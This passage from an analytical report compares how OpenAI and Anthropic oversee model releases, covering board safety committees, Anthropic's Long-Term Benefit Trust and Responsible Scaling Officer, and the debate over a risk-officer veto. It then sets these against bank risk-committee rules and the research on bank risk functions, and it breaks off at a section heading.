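The company's directors can choose the committee's first members themselves or leave the choice to a separate formation committee, which will often have more time to do it well. The committee is more independent if its members fill later vacancies themselves. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. How a member voted should never be grounds for removal. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have none of these protections against removal.

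Committee members' pay should match their workload. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. That may be enough for occasional advice, but a committee that reviews every major release needs far more of its members' time.

Voting rules can decide whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose a committee of six needs four votes to take any decision, and it splits three against three over a launch. The launch has to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but it goes ahead if the committee can only stop launches. Requiring a large majority therefore strengthens the check on launches when the committee must approve them and weakens it when the committee can only stop them. In the second case, the company could compensate by letting any two members pause a launch for a few days while the full committee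 meets.

Members should also be able to call a meeting themselves, because a committee that meets only at the company's request can't respond to an incident the company doesn't want to discuss.

### How OpenAI's committee changed

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Two of the company's safety leaders had resigned earlier that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

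Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, also chaired the new committee. The other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees joined them: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member in June. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would begin with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

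Six of the original nine members worked for OpenAI, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, to whom the other five ultimately answered. The committee had plenty of expertise but very little independence from management. It made some sense as a working group for improving procedures, because the employees knew where the procedures were weak. But it would have been close to useless as a check on releases, since Altman would have helped review his own decisions.

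The 90-day review recommended a different committee. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it.

The change made the committee far more independent of management. Kolter is an expert on machine learning, but the committee lost some knowledge when the people who ran OpenAI's own safety work left it. OpenAI arranged for company leadership to brief the members on the safety tests for major releases, and for the safety and security teams to meet them regularly. Altman left the committee but remained on the board above it.

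### Two boards with nearly the same directors

Since October 2025 the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. This arrangement is meant to put people who care only about the mission above people who also have to think about profit, so it works less well if the same people are in both groups.

The agreements with the attorneys general keep the committee's chair, Kolter, off the company's board. As an observer there, Kolter does not vote on the company's strategy or share responsibility for its revenue. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, every other nonprofit director, and so every other member of the committee, also sat on the company's board.

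A director on both boards may hear the commercial case for a launch in one meeting and judge its safety in another. The agreements require such directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, doubted that people can separate the two roles so neatly. She told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

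The one real advantage of the overlap is that a director who attends the company's meetings will hear about problems sooner. But Kolter gets much of the same information as an observer, without the conflicting duties, so this is a weak reason to keep everyone else on both boards.

The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit board. Ten months later, it had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain objected that this might create conflicts of interest. A customer's interest in a launch is probably weaker than a shareholder's, but a customer still wants the better model on time. The company's board itself decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

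Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026, is also only an observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement with about a month to spare.

The appointment also gave the committee a second member who can judge the technical evidence directly. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The two experts can challenge each other's reading of a test without asking OpenAI's staff to settle the matter. Christiano's past employment at OpenAI makes him slightly less independent of management, but five years have passed since he left.

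Christiano kept a government post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models from several developers. In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano would, as a senior technical adviser, recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This wording ties the recusals to his government job rather than his committee seat, and a committee member who recused himself from everything related to OpenAI would have nothing to do. The recusals keep someone with a duty to OpenAI's nonprofit from testing OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the government, but the government can no longer use one of its best-known experts for evaluations.

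### Anthropic's board and its safety and risk committee

Anthropic relies less on a specialist committee than on control over who becomes a director. The table shows who held the board's seven seats shortly before the company sold shares to the public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |
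| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Holders of voting preferred shares, a class held by investors | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

The Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but with one seat vacant, its three directors made up only half of the six sitting members. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he could have decided the outcome if the Trust's directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it. The Trust could end this problem at any time by filling the seat.

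Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs the full board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Companies whose chair is an executive often appoint a lead independent director, who speaks for the outside directors and can call them together without managers present. At Anthropic this is Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which draws on Anthropic's prospectus.

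The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. Neither works for Anthropic, and the Trust appointed both, so management cannot remove them for an unwelcome decision. In these respects the committee is more independent of management than OpenAI's. Most members of OpenAI's committee also sit on the company's board with Altman, and they can hold those board seats only with the support of the nonprofit's directors, who include Altman.

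Neither of the committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, is an AI researcher, so they need staff or outside advisers to tell them whether a test of a model's abilities was any good. Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which is good preparation for holding back a promising product until the evidence is strong enough. Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who has also worked in the White House. With only two members, the committee has no majority if they disagree, and a single recusal leaves one person to do all the work.

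It is uncertain how much authority Anthropic's board has over an individual release. The company once said its board signs off on deploying new frontier models. But Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board.

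### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to make some of its directors answerable to someone other than investors. The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share, called Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors they can elect grew in stages, from a minority of the board to four of its seven seats.

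The seven founders control a different share, held by a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells to the public. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides, so four people can direct all of its votes. NDTV Profit notes that those matters include electing the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

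Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement does protect the company from shareholders who care only about the next quarter. But the founders run the business, and each has more than 240 million shares in it. Although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, each still has a great deal to gain from successful launches. They may well be the most safety-minded owners a company like this could have, but they are not independent of management or financially disinterested.

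The structure works as its designers intended when the Trust's four directors vote against a release and the other three vote for it. Management loses the vote, and neither the founders, with their 50.1%, nor public shareholders can remove the four, because only the Trust can do that.

If the directors support a release that the trustees think is reckless, the trustees can replace the directors they chose and hope the new ones act differently, but that is a slow way to respond to a launch planned for next week. They cannot dismiss the chief executive. The Trust may have stronger powers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,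 2023), written by the Trust's lawyers, describes only a right to advance notice of key board actions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

### The dispute over the Trust's power

The main disagreement is about who can overrule the Trust. Anthropic set it up with "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained more seats. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

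Critics argue that these provisions could make the Trust subordinate to the people it is supposed to restrain. Stockholders would not even have to use them, because trustees who know about them may avoid choosing directors likely to cause trouble. In June 2026, before Anthropic announced its final voting structure, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's but identified investors' ability to terminate the Trust arrangement as a key difference.

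Anthropic can reasonably defend having a way to override the Trust. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so somebody would need to be able to intervene if they became erratic or incompetent. Anthropic also called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. These reasons don't justify keeping the override's terms secret. loops found no provision for overriding the Trust in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

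After reading the prospectus closely in October 2026, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees vote on certain special matters through their own class of shares, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google receive shares without ordinary voting rights. On this reading, the Trust is fairly safe from outside investors and vulnerable mainly to the founders and employees. Stokel-Walker, by contrast, emphasised that the structure is hard to change because several parties have to agree. They can both be right, since agreement is hard to reach when the parties are divided and much easier when the founders and staff are united.

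The Trust's strength also depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

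Two of the original five trustees had particular expertise in AI risk or national security: Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND. Both had left by April 2024. By mid-2026 the Trust had only three members: Neil Buddy Shah, from global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. thezvi calls it a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That is a fair description, though the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at it. But the Trust then chose directors without a background in AI research for the safety and risk committee, so no trustee or committee member can independently judge the technical evidence.

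After Altman's firing and return in 2023, anxious investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. That answer may reassure investors, but it should be less reassuring to anyone who wants directors to be able to stop a release. OpenAI's staff and investors had no legal right to overrule the directors in 2023, so they had to use threats and persuasion. If thezvi's reading is correct, Anthropic's founders and employees would have a lawful way to overrule theirs.

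## The risk officer: independence and authority

A board committee may meet every few weeks, but questions about a model's safety come up every day. A risk officer is a named executive whose job is to assess risk and challenge the people who take it, including the chief executive.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can give dangerous answers about biology, and relies on a filter to block the worst questions. The head of safety research runs the team that built the filter. The compliance officer makes sure the company publishes the documents and meets the deadlines the law requires. The internal auditor checks whether the filter was tested as described. Before the launch, the risk officer has to judge whether the danger remaining with the filter in place is acceptable, and tell the chief executive if it isn't.

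There are good reasons to keep these jobs separate, even though companies may be tempted to merge them because so few people understand the model. Someone who has spent a year building a filter will find it hard to call it inadequate, and a compliance officer can truthfully report that a model's paperwork is in order even when the company should not release the model.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

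Anthropic has the most clearly defined risk officer of the large AI developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for putting the policy into practice. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also monitors whether the work has enough resources, handles reports of possible breaches, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

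Approving models and reviewing contracts are typical second-line work. The power to interpret the rules is more unusual for someone who must also comply with them, because it lets the RSO decide what counts as a breach.

The approval procedure centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months about the dangers of its models. The company's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the RSO then receive the draft and the criticism, and jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can proceed. After approving the report, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

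The directors and trustees therefore normally hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. But they get the staff's objections as well as the finished report, which makes it harder for management to present a disputed judgement as a consensus.

However, Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every launch. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The joint approval procedure applies to Risk Reports, and the policy sets out no equivalent for these analyses. The RSO still has a general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

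### When the board and the Trust must approve

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk (the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose) plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead.

Suppose tests show that a determined novice can get past the biology filter about once in every thousand attempts. Anthropic could argue that this is rare enough to make the model safe, in which case the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report themselves. It could instead admit that the danger is serious but argue that three competitors already sell models with weaker filters. It would then need the board and the Trust to agree, even though the model and the filter are the same.

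Extra scrutiny makes sense for the second argument because all developers can make it at the same time by pointing to one another. This scrutiny also gives the Trust, whose main power is otherwise to choose directors, a direct say over Anthropic's models.

The two executives can probably avoid this scrutiny by relying on the first argument, since the policy doesn't assign anyone else to decide how much the decision depends on marginal risk. Anthropic limits this temptation by requiring every report to include an assessment of the absolute risk left after safeguards, and to state when that risk is significant. The Trust's right to approve is also not fully secure, because the board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, without its consent.

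### Who holds the post

Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist and one of Anthropic's seven founders, became RSO in October 2024. According to AI Productivity, he replaced Sam McCandlish, another founder, who was also chief technology officer at the time. The Wikipedia article *Jared Kaplan* still listed him as RSO in March 2026.

Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes that job as guiding the long-term research agenda and overseeing the development of the company's foundation models with other senior technical leaders. The person who approves a model on safety grounds therefore also helps run the work that produced it, and the same was probably true of McCandlish.

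This appears to conflict with the European Code's recommendation to keep risk and research under different executives, unless Anthropic has given the Code's risk role to someone else.

There is a reasonable argument for choosing a founder as risk officer. A hired officer who contradicts the chief executive has little independent power, whereas Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, each have one vote on the founders' controlling share. Kaplan can also judge the evidence without help. These advantages put Kaplan in an unusually good position to refuse Amodei. But Kaplan also has a founder's shareholding in Anthropic and has spent years building its models, and so has less reason to refuse than an outsider would.

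### How the role has changed since 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The second version, in October 2024, expanded the officer's duties. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new approach left more to the judgement of the people reading the evidence, including the RSO.

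Anthropic reviewed its own compliance at the same time and found several lapses, which it lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

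The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Its reasons were plausible, since rushed tests can miss a lot and nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Still, it had relaxed two rules soon after failing to meet them. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO jointly propose any changes, so the RSO, who should object to breaches of a rule, can also help remove it.

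The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, changed the grounds a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can cite for refusing a launch. Previously, an RSO who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite the company's implied promise to pause, although that promise had an escape clause. Anthropic now has to explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An RSO who opposes a launch may therefore also have to win an argument about the benefits against a chief executive who can describe them in detail.

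Kaplan defended the change to Time, saying it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It is awkward for the officer who enforces a policy to be one of the main public advocates of loosening it, even though Kaplan may well be right about the competition.

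In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whether or not the policy required it. A chief executive who wants to pause can therefore do so, but the RSO has no rule to invoke if the chief executive doesn't want to.

### Testing an officer's independence

An officer's title reveals little about whether they can resist pressure. Their independence depends on more practical matters:

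- **Reporting line:** an officer who reports to the head of research has to criticise their own manager's work.
- **Dismissal:** if the chief executive can replace the officer alone, every objection carries a personal risk.
- **Pay:** a large bonus or shareholding can make the officer richer when a launch succeeds.
- **Budget and staff:** an officer without analysts has to trust the product team's account of the tests.
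- **Other duties:** an officer who also builds models may have to judge their own work.
- **Access to directors:** an officer who can speak to directors only with the chief executive present may soften the message.

OpenAI has no single equivalent to the RSO. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer as separate posts, and gives none of them an individual right to approve releases. The head of preparedness, perhaps the closest match, is not well placed to challenge the Preparedness Framework process because the job involves running it. The advertisement described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) was for someone to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution.

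OpenAI filled that post in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among other teams, though OpenAI denied disbanding the team. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain's position is therefore probably the closest OpenAI has to a risk officer.

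The table compares the two positions. "Not stated" means that the company's published safety policies do not settle the matter.

| Test | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Not stated | Not stated; one executive took charge of research and safety in July 2026 |
| Who can dismiss the officer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | Not stated; Kaplan has a founder's shareholding | Not stated |
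| Budget and staff | The RSO oversees whether the policy has enough resources, and a team supports the RSO | Research leaders for three risk areas report to Jain |
| Other duties | Kaplan is chief science officer and helps to oversee model development | Jain manages the safety work that a risk officer would need to challenge |
| Access to directors | The RSO and the chief executive jointly send the board their decisions; no stated right to meet directors alone | OpenAI promised regular meetings between its safety teams and the Safety and Security Committee |

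Anthropic's policy gives the officer little protection against dismissal, which is the protection that matters most. The others are worth much less if a chief executive can respond to a refusal by appointing a more agreeable officer. Kaplan's standing as a founder may make this unlikely while he holds the post, but a successor hired from outside would have only the protections in the policy, unless their contract or the board gave them more.

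The RSO's staff are a more encouraging sign, since an officer with another full-time job depends heavily on them. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for a *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* to support the RSO's briefings and run "fire drills" to find weak points in the company's procedures.

Pay is a problem lower down as well. OpenAI advertised the head of preparedness post at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Technology companies normally include shares in pay, and refusing to offer them would make it harder to recruit an expert. OpenAI could pay its risk staff a higher salary instead, though few candidates would prefer that while the company's value was rising quickly.

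OpenAI's reporting line became harder to defend in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving and that the company had put safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both teams. Combining the teams may help safety staff influence a model during training. But if Jain reports to that vice-president, the vice-president could settle a dispute between research and safety without the chief executive or the directors hearing of it.

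Google DeepMind and Microsoft are harder to compare because their 2025 frameworks focus on who makes the decision. At Google DeepMind, the independence of any one officer matters less than who appoints the members of its governance body. Microsoft's responsible executives have authority, but they make the decision, so they cannot independently check it. Neither company's rule on release decisions specifies who can dismiss these people, how the company pays them or whether they can meet privately with directors.

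### A disagreement three days before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in three days. The risk officer has found that the biology filter fails too often and rejects the launch. The chief executive has read the same results but thinks the failures are tolerable and approves it.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for this disagreement. The most natural reading is that the launch has to wait, because the RSO's duties include approving deployment decisions and the two executives decide on Risk Reports together. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also reads version 3 as giving the chief science officer a veto. The RSO is also responsible for interpreting the policy, and could rule that joint approval means both must agree.

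A chief executive who wanted to go ahead could argue that nothing in the policy makes a refusal binding. The launch might also fall between two Risk Reports, in which case the joint procedure would not apply. And if the chief executive can appoint a new RSO by Wednesday, the old one's refusal would not stop the launch.

The board might not find out in time if the two executives fail to agree on a Risk Report, because the policy requires them to inform it only after they approve one. The RSO could call a director, and the directors could intervene, but the RSO would have no procedure to follow and would have to bypass a chief executive who also sits on the board.

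**OpenAI.** The launch can go ahead on Thursday. Jain could persuade the Safety Advisory Group to find the safeguards insufficient, but Altman or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, which would give an investigator a useful record. Unless the launch already required the Safety and Security Committee's approval, Jain would need the committee to act before Thursday to stop it.

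At Google DeepMind, the officer can stop a model's general release only by convincing the governance body that the safety case is inadequate. If the body agrees, the model cannot go on general release under the framework, even if the chief executive disagrees.

At Microsoft, whether an objection stops a release depends on which officer objects. An executive responsible for AI governance can refuse the release, because that executive makes the final decision under the framework. If a delegate objects, the executive who delegated the decision could presumably take it back. The published rule does not require the chief executive's approval, although a chief executive has other ways to pressure a subordinate.

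On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not settle how Anthropic's own rule would work, because a chief executive can hold back a model whatever the RSO thinks. The difficult case is an RSO refusing a launch that the chief executive wants, and there is no known example of this.

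### Should the risk officer have a veto?

The simplest way to settle the Monday dispute would be to let the risk officer block the launch. By then the company has made promises to customers, and a chief executive can nearly always find a reason to consider one more doubt manageable. An officer who can only advise has three days to overcome that pressure. A veto also changes behaviour months earlier, because a product team that knows the officer can block a launch will want to find out what evidence would be enough.

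The main argument against giving the risk officer a veto is that it makes the officer share responsibility for the decision. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in June users start getting past its filter. An officer who approved the launch has to admit a mistake before saying that the model should be withdrawn, and may be slower to see the problem than one who only gave advice. Product teams may also take less care if they can say that the risk officer signed off on the launch.

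A veto can also make an officer more timid. Blocking a major launch is a crisis for everyone involved, so an officer can do it only rarely and may let doubtful cases through to save the veto for a worse one. Writing "I think this is a mistake" causes much less disruption. Safety staff apparently won the argument over GPT-6.1 Astra without a personal veto.

Supporters of a veto can reply that someone has to be responsible for the safety judgement, and that an officer who only advises may escape blame without preventing any harm. Recording the officer's judgement separately from the chief executive's decision would help, as it does with an independent chair, but the officer would still be reluctant to admit an error.

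Removing the RSO's right to approve would restore little independence at Anthropic, because Kaplan already helps oversee the models' development and propose the rules for them. Anthropic would lose a possible check on the chief executive and still have an officer who shares responsibility for the decision.

A better compromise is to let the officer delay a launch and refer it to a board committee. The launch would wait until the committee had heard both sides, and the chief executive alone could not overrule the officer. The officer would not be approving launches, and would find it easier to object because an objection would lead to a hearing rather than a final refusal. Similarly, NASA's technical authorities, who are engineers outside a project's management chain, can take a disagreement to a higher level.

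The officer's power to stop a release has no effect if the officer misses the problem or keeps quiet. The company could require the officer to give the directors a written opinion before every major release, favourable or not. The directors would also need to control the officer's appointment and dismissal, because otherwise a chief executive could choose someone unlikely to use the power.

The committee might struggle to decide between two executives who both know more than it does, especially at Anthropic, where neither committee member is an AI researcher. But if the launch has to wait until the committee decides, its members can at least ask for more evidence or an outside opinion.

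None of this helps if the chief executive and the risk officer agree and are both wrong, which is a particular danger when both are founders who have worked together for years. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to sign off on every model above a certain capability level. Directors would then have to examine the most dangerous models even if nobody in management had objected.

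## Bank risk committees and chief risk officers

Banking law requires both a risk committee and a chief risk officer, so bank regulators have settled who can dismiss the officer, along with several other questions that AI developers are still working out. The published safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify who can dismiss a risk officer.

The American requirement comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis. Publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. In 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion.

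The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY sets rules for risk committees and chief risk officers at bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) covers companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The version for larger companies, in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, has nearly the same rules on the committee and the officer, and adds duties on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. A growing company has time to prepare, because the first set of rules applies from the ninth quarter after its average assets reach $50 billion, and the second from the fifth quarter after they reach $100 billion.

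The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, writes the international counterpart to the American rule. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010, and its *Corporate governance* (2026) has the current wording. These principles are not law in themselves, since national authorities decide how to apply them, but they go much further than the American rule on the chief risk officer.

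| Subject | Regulation YY | Basel principles |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board approves a formal written charter | Each committee has a written mandate, scope and working procedures |
| Chair | An independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and is not close family of anyone who was an executive officer in that time | An independent director who chairs neither the board nor any other committee |
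| Expertise and membership | At least one member has managed risk at large, complex financial firms | Most members are independent, and some have experience of risk management |
| Meetings and records | At least quarterly, with full records that include decisions on risk | Records of what the committee reviewed, recommended and decided |
| Officer's reporting line | Directly to both the committee and the chief executive | Directly to the board or its risk committee, with the right to meet them without executives |
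| Officer's pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The board or committee approves pay, performance review and budget |
| Officer's dismissal | No rule | The board or committee approves it, and the bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor |

### What the committee decides

Regulation YY's three-year cooling-off period applies only to the chair. This fits the argument for making the most independent member the chair, and it allows former employees who know the business to serve as other members. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, would pass the employment test even as chair of OpenAI's committee. The expertise rule would be harder for some AI developers to meet. If it required one member who had assessed the risks of advanced AI models, OpenAI's committee would meet it and Anthropic's would not.

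A bank's risk committee approves policies and oversees how management carries them out. At least once a year, it must also approve the bank's plan for a sudden shortage of cash, and it must approve any material change to the plan before the bank adopts it.

Before a bank offers a new product or line of business that could significantly affect its need for cash, the liquidity rules require senior management to approve it. This approval is the closest thing in the regulation to a release decision. Management must check that the product fits within the level of liquidity risk that the directors have agreed to accept, under both normal and stressed conditions.

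Bank law is a better precedent for a board that sets limits in advance and leaves management to show that each launch falls within them, and a poor one for a board committee that votes on every model. OpenAI had no board-set limit to apply when it had to decide about Astra.

### The officer's two bosses

A bank's chief risk officer oversees its risk limits, checks that people stay within them, and tests the controls. The officer must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee and get the weaknesses fixed in good time.

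The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee, and each line has a use. An officer who reports to the chief executive is present when management makes its plans. Reporting to the committee as well means that someone besides the chief executive hears the officer's objections. The Basel right to meet directors without executives present adds to Regulation YY, which does not guarantee the officer a private conversation with them.

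The Basel Committee also opposes "dual hatting", its term for a risk officer who holds a second executive post. The officer should not manage a business line or have financial responsibility for one. Smaller banks may combine posts if they have no choice, provided the roles are compatible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, which would be hard to reconcile with this principle. The exception for smaller banks would not cover this arrangement, because Anthropic is no longer small.

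AI developers could copy a compromise that some banks have found on whether risk officers should have a veto. Some risk officers sit on the credit committee, which approves a bank's large loans. They learn a lot there, but an officer who has voted for a loan may later have to criticise it. The Basel Committee notes that some banks therefore give the officer a veto but no vote in favour. The officer then never has to endorse a loan, although people may still ask why the officer let a bad one through.

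Under the dismissal rule, a chief executive cannot remove the chief risk officer without the directors' agreement. The public also learns of the removal, and the supervisor can ask for the reasons. A chief executive can still push the officer out by making the job unpleasant, but it is much harder to do so quietly.

### Strong risk functions and bank losses

Researchers have tested whether risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer. The results depend heavily on whether they measured how strong a bank's risk function was or only whether it had one.

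Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives;
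- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They combined the six into an index, with weights derived statistically from the data. Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average company's tail risk was 4.7%.

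Companies with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk a year later. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a 5.4% fall in tail risk in the simplest comparison, and a 13.2% fall when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. The reduction was useful but modest, with the loss on a typical very bad day at about 4.1% to 4.4% of the share price instead of 4.7%.

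The pattern also held in the crisis. In 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and better profits, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. High scorers also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks' outsized holdings.

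By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, as the study broadly defined the role, up from 40% in 1994. The title alone therefore can't explain why some companies fared better than others in the crisis. In 2009 the chief risk officer was still among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the companies.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting lines of banks' chief risk officers in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with the banks' share returns and profits from mid-2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Neither having a risk committee nor putting the risk officer on the executive board made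 a significant difference to share returns.

The most quoted evidence for having chief risk officers report directly to the board is weak. Information on reporting lines was available for only 85 of the larger banks. The officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. Using data from a different year for two or three of those banks could have changed the result.

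Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards, and with more directors from finance, tended to do worse in the crisis, although the link was significant in only some of their tests. They suggest that boards pressed managers to raise shareholder returns before 2007, and that the risks managers took to do so turned out badly. A director can be independent of management and still want more risk than management does. AI developers therefore have reason to consider directors' financial interests as well as their independence from the chief executive. The finding is also weak evidence against the assumption that experts make cautious directors, since people who understand an industry may share its enthusiasms.

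### Why the correlation may mislead

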